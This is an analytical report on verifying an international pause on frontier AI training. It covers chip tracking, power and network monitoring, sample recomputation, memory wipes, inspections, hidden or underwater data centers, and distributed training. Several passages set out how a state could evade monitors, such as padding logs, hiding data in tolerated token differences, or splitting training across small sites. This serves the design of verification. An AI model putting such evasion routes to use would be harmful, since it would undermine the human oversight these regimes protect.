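
Plan A's target of tracing 98.5% of existing chips can be tested against these numbers. Astral Codex Ten refers readers to the scenario's supplement on covert projects for the methods behind the target. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* gives the target as about 99%. For the world's stock at the end of 2025, the difference between the two percentages is 100,000 H100-equivalents.

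What the missing 1.5% could do depends on whose chips they are. At 40% use, and if the owner could network them all, the times would be:

| 1.5% of | H100-equivalents | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world's stock, end of 2025 | 300,000 | 23 hours | 10 days | 3 months |
| The world's stock, end of 2026 (projected) | 780,000 | 9 hours | 4 days | 5 weeks |
| The five largest American owners' chips, end of 2025 | 213,000 | 33 hours | 2 weeks | 4.5 months |
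| China's computing power | 42,000 | 7 days | 10 weeks | 1.9 years |

The figure for China is based on ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which estimates about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries. For comparison, OpenAI was using about 1.7 million at the end of 2025 and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, about 615,000, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

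These times are consistent with Plan A's estimate that a covert project would need a decade or more to reach dangerous AI. Reaching it takes more than a single training run, and Plan A would let lawful developers keep advancing in the meantime. Under a long halt, the same hidden chips would give a covert project a greater advantage, because nobody else would be advancing.

Smuggling makes the target much harder to meet in China. To leave only 42,000 H100-equivalents untracked there, monitors would have to find about 94% of the 660,000 that Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought in, even if they missed nothing else. They would also have to know that they had found that many, but Epoch AI's range for the smuggled total is about 1.3 million wide, some thirty times the number of untracked chips that Plan A allows. Friedman makes the related objection that governments would still have to trust each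 other's initial declarations, and notes that by Plan A's own assessment much of the necessary monitoring work has not started or is behind schedule.

A single worldwide percentage would also treat the two rivals unequally. At 1.5%, the five American companies would have five times as much hidden computing power as China, and Beijing would have little reason to accept that. Governments would do better to set a maximum number of unaccounted-for H100-equivalents for each country, based on the size of training run they consider significant and the time they need to stop it. If that run is 10^26 FLOP and governments need two weeks to respond, a rise from 100,000 missing chips to 200,000 would cut the time monitors have to detect the run from 15 days to about half a day.

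## Checking what declared data centers are doing

Even a perfect chip register would only show monitors where the chips are. Most declared chips would keep working during a halt, and a site lawfully running models for customers would look the same from outside as one training a forbidden model.

Owners would have to declare the jobs their chips run. Baker and colleagues divide checking these declarations into two tasks: confirming that each declared job was what the owner said it was, and confirming that the chips did nothing else. Most methods help with only one task. If monitors re-run a sample of the declared jobs, they learn nothing about any job the owner left out. A power meter may show that the chips were busier than the declared jobs required, but not what they were doing.

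### Power and chip telemetry

Chips use power differently depending on their work. In a large pre-training run, thousands of chips compute together and then wait together while they exchange results, so the whole cluster's power use rises and falls with them. Chips that serve customers start and stop independently, and their load varies with the time of day. A meter on the power supply can record these patterns without anyone seeing the model or the data.

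Telemetry is the data that chips report about themselves, such as temperature, clock speed, power draw and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses these readings, which Nvidia's standard software supplies once a second without slowing the chips down. Telemetry is therefore the cheapest method to start with. But the readings pass through the owner's computers, so the owner could alter them or replay old ones. Monitors who distrusted the owner would need their own meters.

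With their own meters, monitors could also estimate how much computing a site did and compare it with what the declared jobs needed, which Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. Monitors would look for jobs that ran suspiciously slowly, chips that used more power than their jobs required, and power patterns that did not fit the declared work. They would need to know how efficiently a competent developer could have run each job, which researchers cannot yet estimate well. An owner could therefore overstate a job's needs, for example by declaring a million chips for a service that could run on 900,000.

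The meters also have to be accurate. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, a startup's account of its own project, sets a target of at most 10% error in estimating an H100's computing from its power use. If a company had a million H100-equivalents and monitors underestimated the work of each by 10%, it could use 100,000 of them for secret training without the total looking wrong. Random errors would mostly cancel out over a million chips, but a mistake in the assumed relation between power and computing would affect every chip in the same way.

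### Limiting and recording network traffic

When many chips train one model, each computes adjustments to the parameters from its own examples, and the chips combine their adjustments before the next step. Inference needs fast links only within the small group of chips that holds one copy of the model. Traffic between such groups and the outside world is mostly text, and a million tokens (fragments of words) take up only a few megabytes.

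Monitors could therefore allow fast links within each group of servers and limit the traffic between groups. For a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, one round of adjustments is two terabytes. A rack of 72 chips, each with a 400-gigabit-per-second link, can send that in about half a second. A single link of 25 gigabits per second, the speed at which MIRI's draft starts to count separate chips as one cluster, takes nearly 11 minutes. At that speed, sending the adjustments for a run with 50,000 rounds would take about a year.

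Developers can partly get around limits on traffic between servers by compressing the adjustments or exchanging them less often, though this usually makes the training somewhat worse. Reinforcement learning also needs less traffic between servers than older kinds of training, which makes the limits less effective. A limit only works if the owner cannot lay a second cable that bypasses it.

Monitors can also record traffic with a network tap, a device that copies the data passing through a cable. Cankaya explains in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that engineers can add taps to any existing AI data center, either where it connects to the outside world or between the machines inside. A tap between individual chips would record nearly everything, but Baker and colleagues point out that engineers would have to redesign some of the most advanced hardware in the data center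 to fit one, and that some of this hardware comes in the same package as the AI chip. Taps farther from the chips are easier to install but record less. If the owner encrypts the traffic, a tap is useless unless the owner shares the key.

Recorded traffic can include customers' conversations and the model itself, so an owner would not let a foreign government keep a copy. Most designs therefore let the monitors keep only hashes, which are short codes calculated from the data. Changing the data changes the hash, and nobody can recover the data from its hash.

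### Re-computing random samples

Hashes become useful when monitors can later demand the data behind them. The most detailed design for this is by a MIRI researcher, Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. It would work as follows:

1. A tap on the link between a group of servers and the outside calculates a hash for each stretch of traffic.
2. The hashes go to the monitors and to the owner. The owner stores the traffic itself and checks that the tap sends out nothing except correct hashes.
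3. The monitors pick some hashes at random, and the owner loads the matching data into a sealed-off computing room inside the data center.
4. In that room, a computer belonging to each side repeats the work and checks that it was the declared job and that the rules allow it.
5. If both computers agree, the result leaves the room, and nothing else does.

If the data are missing or do not match the hash, the owner fails the check. A result that the computers cannot reproduce is harder to interpret, because the owner may have lied about the job or a cosmic ray may have flipped a bit in a chip's memory.

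Monitors need few samples to detect false logs. If 10% of the logged work is false, 22 random samples have a 90% chance of including a false one. If 1% is false, 230 samples give the same chance. The number of samples needed does not depend on the size of the data center. Cankaya would also have owners keep the data so that monitors could recheck old records with better software, which means a violator would have to fool future detection methods as well as current ones.

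Monitors can also use logs to trace where a model came from. If every training record has to include a hash of the model at the start and end of the run, each run must begin either from fresh random numbers or from a model whose hash appears in an earlier record. A developer who moved a half-trained model to another site would have to account for it there, and monitors could add up the computing power used in both runs.

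Re-computation is weaker against jobs that the owner never logged. It can also miss padding, in which an owner calculates an answer once, logs it ten times so that every sample matches, and uses the time saved for secret training. Cankaya proposes requiring that the logged work explain all the traffic leaving a group of servers. A secretly trained model is of little use until somebody moves it off the servers or uses its answers, and either would send traffic through the network tap.

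A violator might hide data in the exact timing of signals or in unused parts of message headers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes a gateway device that would remove this hidden data. It estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

A serious limitation of monitoring what leaves a data center is that the alarm may come only after training has finished. That may be good enough against a company that wants to stay in the agreement, but a government willing to leave openly, as the Soviet Union left the nuclear test moratorium in 1961, could finish the model and then disconnect the taps.

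Monitors could reduce this risk by periodically wiping the chips' memory. The owner would have to fill the memory with random data from the monitors and prove that all of it was there, which would leave no room for a hidden model. *Memory Wipes*, a report by the English engineering company Amodo on its tests of Nvidia's H200 chips, estimates that wiping one of Nvidia's newer GB200 systems would take about 24 hours including its slow disks, or about 43 minutes without them. A weekly wipe would therefore use up a seventh of the chips' time with the disks, or 0.4% without them. If the disks were left out, somebody would have to guard them.

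### Security features and sealed devices

A chip could also keep its own records. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software. Confidential Computing keeps data encrypted while a chip processes it and lets the chip sign a statement of which program it ran. Baker and colleagues describe how the two could produce a signed certificate for every job, stating the model, code and data used. Monitors would learn exactly what each chip had done, possibly within seconds, without having to infer it from power use or network traffic. In a stricter version, the chip would block forbidden work.

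Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing, and the UK AI Security Institute has used the technology in a pilot with Anthropic to run safety tests confidentially. But *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers in May, describes current versions as poorly suited to the largest models and weak against skilled physical attacks. The second weakness matters because a state that cheats would have the chips in its own building and could spend as long as it liked attacking them.

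Chip security has a poor record even against weaker opponents. Baker and colleagues note that in 2020 a graduate student used a laptop to break an Intel security chip that had a high security certification, and that in 2024 researchers found 55 flaws in related Intel and AMD features. Manufacturers usually cannot repair such flaws in chips they have already sold. Nvidia shipped roughly 4 million data center chips in 2023, and replacing that many H100s would cost about $120 billion.

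Engineers could instead put the security around the chips. A sealed box could enclose a whole server together with a meter or a tap, show if anyone had opened it, and perhaps disable the chips in that case. The box could also block work that the monitors had not approved. Since a specialized company could design it purely for security, it would avoid the compromises that chip designers make for speed. Baker and colleagues think precise checks might need a device for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. One device per rack would be cheaper but less accurate. Engineers have yet to develop sealed boxes strong enough to resist a government.

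### Resident inspectors

Inspectors can check that the equipment is where the monitors think it is, which every other method depends on, but they cannot see what the chips are computing. They can notice a new cable that bypasses a tap, a disconnected meter or a missing rack, probably within a day if they live nearby and may enter at any time.

Cankaya doubts that seals and cameras alone will stop a capable state in the near future, and proposes having people and sensors watch who enters the building and which machines they touch. Inspectors would also take randomly chosen parts away for laboratory tests. Governments have long experience with such arrangements. In nuclear arms control, the host's staff accompany inspectors the whole time, which limits what a spy among the inspectors could see.

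Resident inspectors would also meet the employees. Baker and colleagues suggest that staff should regularly meet monitors in person and confidentially see part of what their employer has declared. An engineer who knows that a cluster trained a model last week could then notice if the employer had declared that the cluster was serving customers.

### How the six layers fit together

These methods belong to the six layers that Baker and colleagues propose. Each layer is a set of related methods that, if fully developed, could check an agreement without the other five. At a declared site they would work like this:

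| Layer | Is each declared job genuine? | Did the chips do anything else? |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Each job has a signed certificate | Approved software makes the chip certify all its work |
| Network taps | Traffic fits the declared job | No traffic remains unexplained |
| Power and other sensors | Monitors re-compute random samples | Power use fits the total of declared work |
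| Whistleblower programs | Staff report false declarations | Staff report secret jobs |
| Interviews | Accounts of the work agree | Staff give away a secret job |
| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, hacking and informants | The same |

The layers fail in different ways. A violator who disguised a training run's power use would still have to explain its network traffic, and one who faked both would still need the staff who helped to stay silent. The three layers that rely on people need little new technology, so they could cover the years before the others are ready. Sensors and taps outside the chips would come next, since engineers can add them to existing hardware. Better chips might take over later, once more efficient algorithms had made even small amounts of undeclared computing dangerous.

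The layers are less independent than this scheme suggests. Cankaya's design uses taps to collect the evidence that re-computation checks, so a violator who defeated the taps would also defeat re-computation. The same inspectors would install the taps and the meters, so those layers could also fail together.

### Chips that neither side can trust

A manufacturer, or a government with influence over one, can hide a weakness in a chip that makes it misreport its work. Cankaya describes an experiment in which researchers did this by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon. Because the layout stayed the same, the change was nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. American monitors therefore have little reason to believe a certificate from a Huawei chip, and Chinese monitors have little reason to believe one from an Nvidia chip. Nuclear arms control researchers have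 tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

Cankaya's design lets each side trust only its own computers. A splitter made of fused glass fibers sends the same light signal to both sides' machines, and no result leaves the data center unless their outputs match. The only parts that both governments have to trust are simple optical ones, which inspectors can examine under a microscope.

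Re-computation makes this harder, because the surest way to reproduce a result is to use the same kind of chip that produced it, which is the chip the monitors distrust. Baker and colleagues suggest having the owner convert its program to run on the monitors' hardware. Monitors could also simulate the suspect chip on trusted ones, but this takes about 10,000 times as much computing and would be practical only for tiny samples.

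### Results that do not repeat exactly

Even an honest owner and an honest monitor can get different results from the same job. Computers round as they add, so the order of the numbers can slightly change the total, and chips that work in parallel do not always add in the same order. Some models also send each request through only part of their network, and the choice of part can vary between runs. A tiny difference may change one word of an answer and then every word after it.

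Monitors who re-compute a site's output would constantly flag honest sites if they demanded a perfect match, but any tolerance lets a violator hide data. Suppose monitors allow 1% of tokens to differ from the re-computed ones. An owner could encode data in the choice of which tokens differ. At a site that produces a trillion tokens a day, this could carry about 10 gigabytes of hidden data a day, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in about 100 days.

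Researchers have made progress on this. Cankaya cites Verde, a system that fixes the order of the additions and gets identical results on several Nvidia chip models. At the May workshop, Roy Rinberg of Harvard University presented a prototype that works even when results vary. But most of this work is about inference, and *AViD Workshop 2026* lists evidence about training, including how much computing a run used, as a direction for future research. Monitors could do without checks on training under a strict halt, but they would need them under a higher cap.

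### Keeping the host's secrets

Methods that reveal more to monitors also put more of the owner's secrets at risk, which matters to governments that expect inspectors to spy. Power readings are the least sensitive because they are coarse, although a detailed enough reading can reveal something about a model's design. Taps and re-computation involve the most valuable data, so they need rules about what may leave the building. Baker and colleagues suggest that a test might report only pass or fail. A dishonest monitor could still send out one bit of information each time by making its own equipment fail on purpose. Cankaya proposes that the parties agree on a maximum number of failures, beyond which they would investigate.

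Zero-knowledge proofs may eventually make the sealed-off room unnecessary. They let someone show that a calculation was correct without revealing the numbers that went into it. Producing these proofs for AI models has taken many orders of magnitude longer than running the models, but *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that the gap has narrowed in the past two years and that real-time proofs of inference are becoming plausible for frontier models.

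### The trials of 2026

Very few people work on these tools. The head of Amodo wrote in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* that the field had about 15 full-time engineers worldwide, and estimated that all research on the technology for international agreements had cost less than £15 million. The article asks the British government to fund such work and admits to "talking our own book", but the field would still be small even if the article exaggerated. Perrigo (2026) also describes a small group of engineers in an August TIME article, *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*.

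Amodo is building a system in Sheffield that combines network taps with re-computation to check inference on one rack of H200 chips. A site with 100,000 such chips would fill more than a thousand racks. The company also works on hashing traffic, analyzing power use and wiping memory, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The article gives no detection or false alarm rates.

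Lucid Computing is installing its tools on two servers with 16 H100s in total, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft would leave unregistered. The servers belong to a government-funded European research institute and do real work for its users. The tools have to confirm where the chips are, what they are used for and which model they have loaded. To do so, they compare a signed list of jobs with power readings, network data and the chips' own certificates.

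The institute's security team will also attack the system by trying to fake power readings, forge certificates, smuggle data through the network and tamper with the hardware. Lucid Computing will not see the plan in advance, and the two have agreed to publish the results, including failures. This makes the project more informative than an ordinary demonstration, but it is planned to take 18 months and had no results when the company announced it. The company says that going from two servers to 100,000 chips "is unsolved" and that its system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack".

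Some of the less prominent work is further behind. Amodo's own review of the field, which Lucid Computing quotes, rates four areas as not on track: the security of the computers that repeat the work, the reporting of results, checks that taps are correctly installed, and physical security and audits. Nobody had begun trying to break a re-computation system. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) judged that governments could verify AI work in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. That would take more than the current fifteen engineers, and governments would have to install specialized hardware and build a data center that both sides had checked.

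### What monitors could use now

In the table, "usable now" means monitors could start with existing equipment or staff. "In trials" means engineers are testing a version on real hardware, and "on paper" means there is a design but no working system fit for the purpose. The delays are rough estimates for a large declared site.

| Method | What monitors learn | Likely delay | Status, December 2026 |
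|---|---|---|---|
| Chip telemetry | Whether chips seem to be training | Minutes to hours | Usable now, but the owner can fake it |
| Monitors' own power meters | Roughly how hard the chips work, and in what pattern | Hours to days | Usable now as a rough check; exact accounting in trials |
| Traffic limits | Whether servers exchange more data than inference needs | Minutes | In trials |
| Hashed traffic recordings | A record that the owner cannot change later | None until monitors check it | In trials |
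| Re-computing samples | Whether logged work is genuine | A day or more | In trials for inference, on paper for training |
| Memory wipes | Whether chips hold hidden data | Until the next wipe | In trials |
| Chip certificates | Exactly which job ran | Seconds | In trials for safety tests, on paper for treaties |
| Sealed devices that block forbidden work | Whether anyone tried it | Seconds | On paper |
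| Resident inspectors | Whether equipment has moved or changed | Hours to days | Usable now |

No method available now reliably detects a forbidden training run in real time. Meters deliver readings within seconds, but monitors need longer to rule out innocent explanations, and a careful violator would disguise the pattern. Chip certificates and sealed devices could reveal a violation immediately if engineers could secure them against the data center's owner.

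Monitors could catch a run of 10^26 FLOP without real-time detection, though. If the run was hidden in false log entries and monitors re-computed samples every day, they could find it after a day or two. By then, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would have done less than a tenth of the work, and monitors would have nearly two weeks left before the illustrative deadline on day 15.

If monitoring had to begin tomorrow, monitors would rely on inspectors, their own meters and conversations with staff. They would probably notice if a whole site with 100,000 H100-equivalents stopped serving customers and trained one model for several days. They would be much less likely to notice if a company secretly diverted 1% of a million chips to training.

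## Looking for undeclared data centers

Readings from declared sites would do little to help monitors find a data center that a government had built in secret. Nuclear inspectors learned in Iraq how much they could miss by checking only what a state had declared.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly checked the reactor fuel that Iraq had declared at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and always found it there. They did not enter other buildings in the same complex, where Iraqi scientists were working on uranium enrichment. They also didn't know about Tarmiya, a plant Iraq had built to enrich uranium with large magnets. Tarmiya had no security fence, and its electricity came through buried cables from a substation several kilometers away, so it looked unimportant from above. Thousands of people worked on the program. Western intelligence agencies suspected that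 Iraq wanted a bomb but did not detect that it was using magnets to enrich uranium.

Iraq's uranium enrichment magnets became known only after the country lost the Gulf War in 1991 and had to admit inspectors with much wider powers. A defector described them, and in June inspectors photographed trucks carrying them away while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, a voluntary supplement to a state's safeguards agreement. Inspectors had mostly checked that declared material was still in place, and the Protocol made them better able to find what a state had not declared. A state that accepts it must declare much more, including uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit on 24 hours' notice, or two hours for a building at a site they are already inspecting. They may interview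 operators and wipe surfaces for particles of uranium or plutonium, which can remain for years after the equipment has gone. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that the IAEA also uses satellite images to check states' reports and plan visits.

An AI agreement could copy most of this. Owners could declare every building on a data center campus and every large order of cooling equipment. But AI chips leave behind no equivalent of the particles, so a room that once held them looks like any other empty room with a large power supply.

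### Signs of a hidden site

A site with the 100,000 missing H100-equivalents would need about 140 megawatts. Supplying that much power usually takes large transmission lines, which Scher and colleagues note are visible even in public satellite images. They would have inspectors visit every aluminum smelter to check for hidden chips. They rate power records as very useful to foreign monitors for clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, but do not include them for smaller clusters.

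A steady load of 10 megawatts is weak evidence of a data center, because paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines draw similar loads. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States. A violator could also stay out of the utility's records by generating its own power. But a gas plant producing 140 megawatts would burn roughly 800,000 cubic meters of gas a day, so it would need a pipeline, which monitors could look for.

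Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. A data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square meters but needs cooling towers or very large chillers, which is unusual for a building that small. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. The chillers for 1,000 H100-equivalents look like those of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100-equivalents fit into a 12-meter container. This explains why the satellite program that Koopmanschap and Barten cite missed the sites below 10 megawatts. A violator could also put its chips inside a big factory that already has cooling towers.

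Researchers can find many data centers using public information when nobody is hiding them. Epoch AI's search covered about 15% of the world's AI computing power in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters*, and nearly three times as much ten months later. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates one site's computing power at 199,000 H100-equivalents from satellite images, cooling equipment and regulatory filings, but a state hiding a data center would not submit such filings.

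The most detailed study of a hidden site this size is *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026), which estimates that 100,000 H100s would fill 75 to 100 sealed pods on the seabed. In a modest current, their heat would warm the sea surface by less than 0.3°C, which is within natural variation. Underwater microphones might pick up the hum of the electrical transformers from 5 to 20 kilometers away, but ships and wind farms hum at the same frequency.

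Building and repairing the underwater pods would be much harder to hide. Perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables, and monitors can track them. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 H100s, the run was interrupted about every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would be interrupted about every half hour, and technicians cannot reach the chips in a sealed pod. Teague and colleagues conclude that a mine or an ordinary industrial building would be a better hiding place.

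An undeclared data center on land is easiest to notice during construction. Its builders must order transformers and chillers, and customs records may show imports that no declared project explains. A buyer can claim that the equipment is for a factory, so monitors would need to check such claims. If the site was finished before the halt began, they would have to search old satellite images and sales records.

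Staff movements are a weaker sign. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission, and guessed that the Americans were building a bomb. Monitors could look for AI researchers who disappear from public view. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that the most important group probably numbers in the hundreds, so monitors could feasibly list them. But a lack of publications would be weaker evidence during a halt that also restricted research, because everyone would publish less. A violator that reused a known design would also need few well-known researchers.

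Intelligence agencies can intercept messages, recruit informants and break into computers. They would probably not detect the training itself, because the chips exchange data inside the building and the operator can cut the outside connection. Seismic sensors can pick up the vibration of cooling machinery, even underground, but only from nearby, so they can help confirm a suspected site but not search a whole country. MIRI's draft would forbid concealment meant to defeat other countries' satellites and intelligence, including camouflage, but an ordinary factory roof hides chips just as well.

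Insiders could also reveal undeclared data centers. Under the draft, whistleblowers could report anonymously, contracts could not bar them from reporting, and governments would offer them and their families asylum. Nuclear safeguards include no such protection. But Baker and colleagues point out that whether anyone reports depends heavily on how many accomplices a violator has and how loyal they are. Iraq is a discouraging example, because thousands of people kept the magnets secret until the country had lost a war.

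### From suspicion to a finding

None of these signs proves a violation, so somebody has to look inside. Under MIRI's draft, a challenge inspection, meaning a visit at short notice to a suspected site, would start like this:

1. A government or a whistleblower gives credible information to the technical body, which compares it with other reports.
2. A government requests an inspection. The Executive Council can approve it, ask for more information or drop the matter.
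3. If the council approves, the host has 24 hours to give access. Meanwhile others may watch the site, and officials may search people and vehicles that leave.
4. Inspectors whom both the host and the accuser have approved enter the building.

Inside, the inspectors would first look for racks of AI chips, which are hard to mistake for anything else. They would count the chips, record models and serial numbers, and compare these with the register. To find out what the chips had been doing, they could copy the logs and memory of randomly chosen servers. A training run normally uses most of a cluster, so a few dozen servers should be enough unless the owner had erased them. The inspectors would tell the council only what is relevant to the agreement, such as the number of chips. The parties would negotiate how much else the host may shield.

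The owner of an undeclared data center could erase the evidence of training well within 24 hours, but getting rid of the chips would be much harder. A cluster of 100,000 H100s in eight-chip servers weighs about 1,600 tonnes, and workers would have to carry out one server every seven seconds to remove them all in that time. Because an undeclared cluster of that size is itself a violation, inspectors would not have to prove that anyone had trained a model on it. A small cluster would be easier to remove, since sixteen H100s fill only two servers, which two people could drive away in a van.

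The approval step is the weakest, because the council's consensus rule would let the United States or China block an inspection of its own territory. MIRI modeled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes against it within 12 hours. An AI agreement should use the convention's rule, perhaps with a penalty for frivolous requests.

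The draft also allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. If intelligence had narrowed the search to 100 equally suspicious buildings, 20 inspections would have a 20% chance of finding the undeclared data center. Monitors would therefore need good evidence from other sources before requesting an inspection.

### Training spread over many small sites

A violator could also avoid using a large site by having many small sites each train a copy of the model and occasionally combine their adjustments over the internet. MIRI's draft forbids this, but it requires registration only for clusters above 16 H100-equivalents. Anyone who found one unregistered site might be unable to show that it belonged to a network.

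In April 2026 MIRI reported that the limit left a gap because it counted only computing speed, and some older chips are slow but have a lot of memory. Fifty of Nvidia's A100 chips are about as fast as 16 H100s but have 4,000 gigabytes of fast memory instead of 1,280. More memory lets each site hold a larger model, which makes training over slow connections more efficient. MIRI added a second limit of 1,280 gigabytes per unregistered cluster. It estimated that this would nearly double an evader's cost and require five times as many sites.

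The full paper followed in May. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, lowers the extra cost to about 50% for a run of 10^25 FLOP but keeps the fivefold increase in sites. These are the cheapest networks without the memory limit, assuming ordinary internet connections and up to two years of training:

| Size of run | Sites | Hardware cost | FLOP one data center would need for an equally good model |
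|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3×10^24 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4×10^24 |
| 3.8×10^25 FLOP | 625 | $441 million | 1.2×10^25 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1×10^25 |

The last column shows how inefficient this method becomes. The 75,000 chips in the largest network could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in about 38 days if they were in one building. Spread out, they could take up to two years and produce a model that one data center could match with a fifth of the compute.

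The memory limit also affects only the middle of the table. The cheapest networks for 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP already use sites with 16 ordinary H100s, which together have exactly 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so the new rule would not change them.

All these figures come from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments. Rahman fitted its main settings to models with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies, then extended them by a factor of 10 to 300 in model size and up to 250 in the number of copies. The largest real run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used 4.8×10^23 FLOP, about half of MIRI's limit, and its results were somewhat better than the simulator had predicted. Rahman is confident that small networks can exceed the proposed limits but much less sure of the numbers above 10^26 FLOP. The simulator also assumes that the evader has plenty of good data and can keep the secret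 for two years.

### Could such a network stay secret?

Rahman's later figures weaken MIRI's argument that such a network would need too many technicians to stay secret. Meta's run had about one failure per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a network of 4,706 sites would have about 36 failures a day, which a few dozen technicians could repair. A network of 34 sites would have one failure every four days. Installing thousands of sites would take more people, but a government could use telephone engineers who did not know what the boxes were for. Rahman rates whistleblower programs as highly effective against private evaders but barely effective against states.

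Internet traffic would not reveal the network either. Rahman calculates that each site could need less than 40 megabits per second, below the average American household's download speed, and could disguise its traffic pattern. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests asking internet providers to look for suspicious transfers if the memory limit proves insufficient, but concedes that competent evaders might get around this. It also considers requiring owners to register smaller clusters, which would make tracking more intrusive. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training keeps improving, physical signs of frontier training could fade within a decade.

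Nobody has measured how likely monitors are to find such a network, so the chances below are rough guesses. They cover the whole period from the first purchases to the end of the run, and they assume that the violator is a government and that the methods are independent:

| | One disguised building | 4,706 small sites | 34 small sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 100,000 | 75,000 | 540 |
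| Run | 10^26 FLOP in 29 days | 10^26 FLOP in up to two years | 10^25 FLOP in up to two years |
| Found by images or power use | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Found by purchases or payments | 20% | 20% | 2% |
| Found by insiders or intelligence | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Found by accident | 0% | 10% | 1% |
| **Found by at least one** | **71%** | **64%** | **13%** |

The 40% figure for images and power allows for a competent disguise, without which monitors would very probably notice the building. Satellites can't pick out small sites, because 16 H100s with their cooling draw only about 22 kilowatts, roughly as much as a restaurant. The large network involves more people for longer, which makes up for this by creating other chances of detection. Someone would probably come across one of its thousands of sites, but local police might never tell foreign monitors, and losing one site would not stop the training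 run.

On these guesses, a government that wanted to train with 10^26 FLOP would gain little secrecy by splitting its chips among thousands of sites, and would wait much longer for a worse model. It would do better with one disguised building. Monitors would have their best chance of finding that building while workers were constructing and equipping it, since they would have only 29 days once the run began.

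The small network is harder to find because its 540 chips are far too few for any worldwide count to show that they are missing, and it needs so few people that a government could choose them for loyalty. Monitors should expect to miss some training runs of 10^25 FLOP, even if they would probably find a network built for runs ten times as large.

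## Getting states to accept inspections

Monitors can look for disguised data centers from outside, but they cannot confirm what is in a building unless the host government lets them in. Meters, taps and resident inspectors at declared sites also require the host's consent. A government that follows the rules and wants frontier training to resume seems to have good reason to consent, but it might still refuse.

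### Why an honest state might refuse

Iraq fooled inspectors in the 1980s and was still obstructing them in the late 1990s, when it no longer had banned weapons to hide. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) traces this to Saddam Hussein's fear of being overthrown. The United States was helping his domestic enemies, and the CIA had placed people on earlier inspection teams. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the office that concealed the weapons programs also ran his personal security. Senior American officials took his refusals as evidence that he had weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

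Coe and Vaynman argue that one problem has blocked most arms control. Inspections must reveal enough to catch cheating in time, but not so much that the inspecting state would gain more by exploiting what it learned than by keeping the deal. A deal is possible only if some level of access both deters cheating and is safe for the host.

Their model shows what determines the least access. If future gains count as much as present ones, a host will keep the deal when

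(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to cheat succeeds within a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors catch an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the most the deal can offer the host, G is what the host would gain from successful cheating compared with being punished, and k is what the host gives up by trying. Suppose λ is 0.3 and, in arbitrary units, S is 10 and k is 1. Then τ must be at least 29% if G is 20, and at least 71% if G is 30. A host that could safely allow only enough access for a 50% chance of detection could make a deal if G were 20 but not if it were 30.

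In this model, a deal would always be possible if inspections did not weaken the host's security, however tempting it was to cheat, because perfect monitoring would leave neither side worse off than having no deal. The obstacle is therefore that the inspecting state cannot credibly promise not to use what it learns against the host. In the model, a successful cheat also becomes known at once. But a government could use a secretly trained AI system without revealing it, so monitors of an AI agreement would have to catch an even larger share of attempts.

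The period between the world wars fits Coe and Vaynman's argument well. Spies could count battleships, which took years to build in open dockyards, so the great powers limited them without inspections. Limits on armies and aircraft would have required inspectors, and Britain objected, partly because inspectors would have exposed what a minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". But Coe and Vaynman chose the cases themselves, and other factors, such as domestic politics, also caused negotiations to fail. Their evidence shows that the trade-off between verification and security is common and serious, but not that it explains most failures.

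### What inspectors could learn in a data center

Choussat and Khoja would have inspectors work alongside the staff of AI companies and data centers, question them, and examine hardware and research projects. This access would make a forbidden training run at a declared site very hard to hide, but it would also be useful to a spy. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive, and anyone who copied them would have the product of the whole training run. Inspectors might also see customers' conversations and learn which engineers were worth recruiting.

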